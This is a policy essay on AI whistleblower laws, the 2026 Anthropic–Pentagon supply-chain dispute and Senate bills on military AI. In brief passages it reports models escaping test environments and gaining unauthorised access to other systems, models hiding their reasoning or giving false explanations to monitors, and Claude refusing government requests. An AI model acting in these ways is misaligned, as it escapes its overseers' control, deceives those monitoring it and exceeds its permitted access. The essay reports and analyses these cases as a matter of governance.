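In the summer of 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it. Many of them were publicly contradicting their employers, since OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them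 in risky settings.

The developers had done what supporters of the strategy hope for, but Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill. The idea of protecting whistleblowers survived, however. Newsom appointed a working group, whose draft report included a section on the subject, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

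The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Its whistleblower rules apply to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rules protect individuals only under certain conditions.

- **Who speaks.** The rules cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
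- **To whom.** They can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and the public are not on the list.
- **About what.** They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the new law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

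The law forbids companies to retaliate against protected employees or to use contracts that would silence them. Because retaliation is hard to prove, an employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report.

| What staff asked for in 2024 | What SB 53 gives them |
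|---|---|
| No promises of silence about risks | Bans contracts that block reports to the listed recipients, but not promises to avoid public criticism |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Large companies must run an anonymous internal process, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors |
| Freedom to criticise in public | Nothing specific |
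| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Nothing |

The law's provisions on contracts and anonymous reporting closely resemble the staff's demands, and *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) connects them with the concerns of employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But developers were only one influence on the law. A California State Assembly analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labour groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations, including TechNet, said they would oppose it unless it was changed.

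An earlier version of California's whistleblower rules protected any "employee", according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final version covers only those whose job involves safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Business lobbying is a likely explanation, but the sponsors also had reason to compromise because the governor had already vetoed one AI bill. The restriction is a bad one because an engineer who trains a model may notice a danger before the safety team does, yet an older California statute gives her the right to report only breaches of the law.

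The thresholds exclude many disputes too. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she was right about the launch, such concerns would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

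AI companies had begun writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 now requires them to comply with the ones they publish. Breaching a framework therefore breaks the law, and a covered employee can report the breach without proving that anyone was in danger. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The federal bill

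In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if it would cause fewer than 50 casualties.

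Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported that 22 groups had endorsed the bill, but PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows it still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

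They also found an important gap in the federal proposals, which don't make clear whether taking back an employee's shares, the threat Kokotajlo faced, would count as illegal retaliation. They suggest adding one sentence to settle this. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that the bill might not cover outside evaluators whom companies hire to test their models.

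A larger danger is that Congress will offer whistleblower protection in exchange for overriding state AI laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the House version, has also led efforts to override those laws. He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition rejects any such exchange because employees would have fewer violations to report if there were fewer AI laws.

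### The warnings of 2026

In February 2026, insiders' warnings worried the technology industry but "hardly" registered in the White House and Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). By September, they were drawing much more attention. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that "Jacob is correct" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Fortune, 2026).

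Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that he would have started to receive after six. This made his warning more credible, but it was not whistleblowing in the legal sense because he had no violation to report. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and was worried about what competition would lead it to do later.

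Within a week, senators were negotiating over a requirement that AI companies show they are taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Those incidents are probably the main reason Congress was readier to listen in September than in February, and Senate negotiators are unlikely to have started from nothing in six days. The warnings may still have mattered, because legislators could see from them that people inside the companies did not regard the incidents as isolated mistakes.

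OpenAI had also slowed the release of its Astra model in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) attributes this to the company's finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In September OpenAI decided to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Developers who test models for such risks may influence releases more through their ordinary work than their colleagues do by speaking in public.

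On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy human monitors. Several people feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

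OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company said staff complaints had caused these steps, and neither has publicly linked a release decision to the article since. The article appeared less than two weeks ago, so the lack of a public link is weak evidence that the complaints had no effect.

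Some employees want to keep the most powerful models for internal use. Anthropic objected in its reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was already using an unreleased system, Model 2, heavily for coding and other work. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

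SB 53 would have protected any safety staff among Mills's sources if they had gone to the attorney general, but it does not protect them for talking to a reporter. They may still have thought the press more useful. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a company breaks the rules on frameworks and reporting, but SB 53 gives no one the power to block a model. Employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so an official complaint might never become public.

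### Why safety reached the statute book first

Objections to military AI have not produced a law comparable to SB 53, partly because the law safety campaigners ended up with was modest. SB 53 lets certain people report a danger, and legislators could vote for it without deciding how likely the danger is. LawAI describes whistleblower laws as minimally burdensome to industry. They also appeal to both parties, and OnLabor notes that more than 30 senators belong to a caucus for protecting whistleblowers. SB 1047 would have required more of companies, and it failed. Researchers who want a ban on autonomous weapons are asking for a law closer to SB 1047, or stricter.

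The two campaigns also have different opponents. State AI safety laws restrict companies, and one of the leading companies supported SB 53, whereas limits on military AI restrict the government itself. States can do little about the Pentagon, so federal legislators would have to impose those limits. The Pentagon is an important customer of AI companies and can argue that the limits would help China.

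Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicts that officials will listen to experts when they do not understand a problem. Few politicians can judge whether a model is hiding its reasoning, so they need to ask the people who built it. Military officials, however, are much more confident that they understand targeting, and they have their own experts.

### Can these protections cover classified work?

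SB 53 does little to help a developer who objects to military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a Google engineer thought a lawful Pentagon use of Gemini could kill hundreds of civilians, she could not rely on the catastrophic-risk provision. If she instead found the model could escape Google's control, the exclusion would probably not apply, even though the Pentagon was a customer.

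Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because sending classified information to a state attorney general without authorisation could be a crime. But whistleblowers can be protected even when their work is classified. US law already bars defence contractors from punishing employees who report certain wrongdoing, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to recipients such as the Pentagon's inspector general or members of Congress. Separate rules cover contractors to the intelligence agencies. Employees must report classified details through secure channels to people with clearance, so the public may never learn of them.

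These routes suit an engineer who discovers that a model is inventing intelligence reports and that a contractor is covering it up, but not one who thinks a lawful bombing campaign is wrong, because whistleblower law protects reports of wrongdoing or danger rather than objections to policy. Most developers would have nothing to report in the first place. On an isolated network, Google's engineers cannot see what officers ask Gemini to do, so they would learn of a problem only if the government or a cleared colleague told them.

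## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that cannot monitor how armed forces use its model can still set conditions before selling it. Anthropic set such conditions, and when the Pentagon told it to drop two of them in February 2026, it refused. Within hours, the Pentagon had a deal with another supplier. Other companies had abandoned their limits before anyone forced them to, so this dispute is the best available test of whether a limit that a company keeps can restrain a government.

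### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic had been a favoured supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, and Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting.

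Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026 in a memo that called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. Such a clause does not restrict uses that the law doesn't address.

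Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines, for different reasons. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", such as combining huge numbers of personal records. A better model could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but would make the surveillance problem worse.

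Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If both sides meant what they said, they were mainly arguing about who would decide on future uses.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

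Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, later observed that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

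On Thursday Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help move its systems to another supplier.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

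### What the designation does

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its systems, whether the company sells them directly or through a contractor. Congress created the first such power in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry left those systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

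Hegseth used two separate statutes against Anthropic. Challenges to them go to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Exclude the supplier from its contracts and subcontracts |
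| Which court ruled | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" went much further than this. A law firm that advises the army and uses Claude to draft letters would have had to give up one or the other. Lin held that Hegseth had no power to impose such a boycott. Before she blocked it, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with the company, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

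### Why the courts disagreed

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against them in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Her evidence is strong. The Pentagon's records contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic until after Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

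The government also changed its account of the danger. It first said that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, government lawyers argued that the company might tamper with a later version. They conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

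The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to pause the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the judges expected the company to suffer some irreparable harm. But they did not want to manage military purchasing during a war over what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

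In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

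Lin had given less weight to similar incidents. The government cited in her court a case in which Claude refused a request from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The trouble over the operation began with a remark an Anthropic executive made to another supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

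The wording of the statutes probably explains part of the disagreement, because the term "any person" easily covers an American company that trains its own model to refuse things, while "adversary" is an odd fit. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind. At the hearing in May, Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

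The ruling matters to other AI companies too. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls it troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) because it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. All the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reasoning, an ordinary safety measure like this could help justify excluding a company that the Pentagon has stopped trusting.

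Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts but cannot enforce the wider boycott. The government has argued that Lin's decision does not affect the separate designation in Washington, as MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that they probably would, because the full court has since 2018 reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

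Even a complete victory for Anthropic might not protect the next company that refuses. In June Trump told agencies to end agreements with suppliers that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets this as an attempt to prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute.

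### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI in February, and staff at both companies published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" before Anthropic's deadline. They believed officials were playing the companies against each other by making each afraid that its competitor would sign first. They wrote that this could succeed only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

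The letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, and Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on the day of the deadline. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* then counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost 1,000.

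Most of the early signatories were Google staff, whom Turner was also organising at the time. This was a weakness, because OpenAI was about to sign and perhaps only 50 or 60 of the first 450 signatories worked there.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work that Friday night. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines, and the company said its contract protected them. The published extract of the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes". It ruled out letting the model direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where the law or Pentagon policy required human control.

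Critics replied that OpenAI had obtained a promise to follow rules that the Pentagon could change. This objection is serious because Crowell & Moring expected in June that the department would soon update its main policy on autonomous weapons, possibly radically, and a contract limit that depends on the policy might change with it. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because OpenAI had just taken his company's place, told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater" and that some of the public statements about them were "straight up lies". Altman, apparently in response, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

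OpenAI also said it would run the model through its own cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved, an argument that deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic's limits existed only on paper, and the company could not have known if the Pentagon broke them. In principle, a weaker clause with working technical controls could restrain an army better than a strict clause that nobody can check.

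Within days OpenAI revised the agreement. Altman admitted that the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new text prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. Such surveillance was much of what had worried Anthropic. Tillipman's doubts about whether OpenAI could enforce the clause still apply.

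The revision is the best evidence that developers outside Anthropic achieved something. But angry customers were complaining too, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a surveillance clause only days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. It may have needed a supplier by then, but its decision also fits Lin's conclusion that Anthropic's real offence was defying the Pentagon in public.

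### The court brief

In March, employees of Google and OpenAI, including Jeff Dean, filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Anthropic. The 38 signatories in California argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage the people who understand AI best from openly debating its dangers.

Lin cited the brief twice to show that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government did not dispute this, so she would probably have reached the same decision without the brief. Staff of the two companies also filed a brief in Washington, where Anthropic lost even though 15 outside briefs supported it and only one supported the government.

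The brief may have had more effect at the Pentagon. According to The New York Times, the Google signatures added to the distrust some officials had felt towards the company since Project Maven.

This wariness had no obvious lasting result. Google signed its classified deal on 27 April, on terms that seem to favour the Pentagon. On 1 May, nine weeks after Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies, including Google. The officials who had doubts may have been too junior to influence the outcome, or the contract's wording may have reassured them. They may also have decided to protect the Pentagon against unreliable suppliers by using more of them. If so, the protest encouraged a change that makes the next refusal less effective.

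### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Replacing Anthropic took the Pentagon much longer than signing a new supplier. OpenAI signed within hours, but on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. In September the Pentagon still expected to need until October to move its classified work. Lin's injunction explains little of the delay, because it expressly allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers. Officers had built Claude into their tools and procedures, which had to be rebuilt for a new supplier.

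The January memo was partly meant to speed up such changes. It told programme managers to build systems from parts they can replace "at commercial velocity". It also told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release. If this works, the next company to withdraw will cause only a few weeks of inconvenience, and developers who want to use their employer's refusal as leverage will have less than Anthropic had.

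### When could companies refuse together?

The staff letter treated substitution as a problem that solidarity could solve. A simple model shows when this would be true. Suppose two companies would both prefer to sell AI with the red lines in place. If both refuse "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon has to accept the limits, and each company gets a payoff of 3. If only one refuses, it gets 0, and the other takes all the work and gets 4. If both accept, they share the work on terms neither wanted, and each gets 1. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

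| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A accepts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by accepting, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B refuses, and 1 instead of 0 if B accepts. B faces the same payoffs, so both accept and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing what the other company will do does not help. A company certain that its competitor would refuse would be especially tempted to sign.

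The letter's reasoning works if a company that breaks ranks suffers for it. Suppose that staff resign and customers leave when a company accepts alone, reducing its payoff from 4 to 2. Now A prefers to refuse if B refuses (3 against 2), but still prefers to accept if B accepts (1 against 0), so its best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B refuses, A can expect 3*p* from refusing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 from accepting. A should therefore refuse if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to refuse.

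Punishment raises that threshold. If the government designates a lone refuser a supply-chain risk, so that it gets −2 instead of 0, refusing is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2, which is better than accepting only if *p* is above 75%. If there are three competitors who decide independently, and any one of them could replace the companies that refuse, each would have to be about 91% likely to refuse (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). An open letter from a small minority of staff cannot make a company that confident that its competitors will refuse.

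Several things could make joint refusal more stable. Developers could discourage their own company from breaking ranks by credibly threatening to leave if it signs. A final court victory for Anthropic would make refusing alone less damaging. Repeated negotiations would also help. Suppose the companies in the table face the same choice every year, and cooperation ends for good once one of them breaks ranks. A company that breaks ranks then gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it should keep refusing if it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. But AI companies in a race may not be that patient.

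Companies could not easily sign a formal pact either, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors on terms of sale. Altman did ask the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, but Google's reported terms look weaker. A law that applied to all suppliers would solve the problem most directly, since no company could then win a contract by accepting fewer limits.

The model also makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the Pentagon would give in if every company refused, although it could invoke the Defense Production Act or download an open-weight model. The second is that every company wants the red lines. xAI had already agreed to "any lawful use", and a company that doesn't object to the terms isn't defecting by accepting them. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all refused, the Pentagon would have had a worse choice of models in 2026, and perhaps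 a stronger reason to compromise, but it could still have bought one elsewhere.

### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The government can make its case without having any sinister purpose. In a democracy, voters choose the people who direct the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits. Amodei was not elected, and if his company can forbid a lawful operation, it has a share of military power without any of the accountability. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Still, an officer would understandably not want to make that call while missiles are in the air.

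AI makes the dependence worse than it is with most equipment, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company has chosen. An army can test for refusals, but not in every situation that a war might produce. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer, who works at a think tank close to the Trump administration, also wrote the only outside brief for the government in Washington.

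Anthropic's supporters reply that "lawful" is a low standard when the law has not caught up with the technology. Elected officials have mostly never voted on the mass analysis of purchased data by AI, so a company that declines to help with it is not overruling a democratic decision, at least until Congress makes one.

The simpler reply is that a seller may decline a sale. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government can just not buy Claude if the model does not meet its needs. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors, and even Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. There is little disagreement on this narrow point. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes the government as having chosen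 a rarely used statute over the ordinary ways of ending a contract, and that choice is difficult to defend as a mere preference for another supplier.

An AI developer's right to refuse the Pentagon is easiest to defend when the refusal has little effect. Because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI, Anthropic had no veto, and Hegseth's complaint that it was trying to "seize veto power" was exaggerated. But a refusal that left the Pentagon with no supplier would be much closer to a veto. Developers who hope to restrain the armed forces by refusing together are hoping for that situation, and they would then need a better justification for holding such power without being elected.

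## From developer pressure to binding law on military AI

Congress has the standing that Anthropic lacked in its dispute with the Pentagon. Voters elect it, and a limit in law would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary. After the dispute, several senators proposed such limits, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put some of them into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Developers' influence on this is hard to judge, because the United States went to war with Iran the day after Anthropic's deadline and much of the wording came from a rule the Pentagon had written for itself.

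### The Pentagon's existing rule

Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomous weapons in the US armed forces since 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It does not ban them, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that protect a ship from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it for urgent military need.

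The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the US government explained that human judgment requires involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. Suppose an officer studies a valley, concludes that only enemy fighters are there, and releases 50 drones that choose their own targets for the next hour. The officer has arguably exercised appropriate judgment, although Anthropic would not have let Claude run those drones.

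Putting the directive's wording into a statute would still help, because the Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own but would need Congress to change the law.

### What the senators proposed

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the first bill, the AI Guardrails Act (S.4113), in March. It covered both of Anthropic's red lines, lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. It also covered the launch of nuclear weapons.

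Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, is stricter than Anthropic's own terms. Under the bill, the Pentagon could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon, with a few exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks. Most of the exceptions come almost word for word from Directive 3000.09, which lists them as weapons that can skip senior review. Gillibrand turned this list of low-risk weapons into a list of nearly all the autonomous weapons the Pentagon could have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had offered to help the Pentagon make autonomous weapons more reliable, and a ban on developing them would seem to rule that out.

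Gillibrand listed the surveillance techniques that the Pentagon could not use. They include using AI to match a person's identity across datasets, map their habits or contacts, give them a threat score or put them on a watchlist. This responds to Anthropic's worry about combining scattered records. But the list protects only "United States persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) who are inside the country. It would not cover an American student in Paris or anyone in Tehran.

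Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, followed on 8 June. It would allow autonomous weapons but make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and require that commander to keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". A drone that lost contact with its operators could not pick new targets. The bill also covers AI that recommends targets to people, which a ban on autonomous weapons would miss. However, it exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, and Pentagon lawyers might fit a good deal of current software into that exemption.

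Two parts of Schiff's bill address earlier complaints from developers and their supporters. The first would hold the Pentagon to its own ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so officials could not loosen the standard by rewriting the document. OpenAI's critics had complained that its contract lacked such a safeguard. The second would let everyone who develops AI for military purposes report concerns about safety or civil liberties to oversight officials. California's SB 53 does little for people doing this work. However, the defence secretary would write the detailed procedures, which is a weakness if the complaint is about the secretary.

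Senator Mark Kelly's amendment in the defence bill would keep humans in authority over lethal force when AI helps to find and attack targets (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Kelly had also written a separate bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance in the United States | Nuclear weapons |
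|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red lines | No use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance of Americans | Not one of the two red lines |
| Gillibrand's bill | Banned, with exceptions | No AI to identify, track, score or list US persons | No AI to choose targets or launch |
| Schiff's bill | Allowed if a named commander keeps control | No location tracking without legal authority, and limits on buying personal data | A human must stay in the chain of decisions |
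| Senate committee's draft | Allowed with "appropriate levels of human judgment" | A more general ban on monitoring and profiling | No AI decision to launch |

### The Senate committee's draft

The committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and it includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The Republican majority accepted it into the main draft. Given the short time, staff from both parties had presumably agreed on most of it beforehand.

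The committee kept the Pentagon's phrase about appropriate judgment and added Kelly's phrase, requiring that systems let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also spelled out what appropriate judgment requires in more detail than the directive does. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses.

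These additions are useful because an investigator can learn much more from a record of why a drone targeted a particular house than from its operators' memories. But Gillibrand's ban on most autonomous weapons had become a set of conditions for using them, so the drones in the valley would still be legal if the officer could watch them and call them back.

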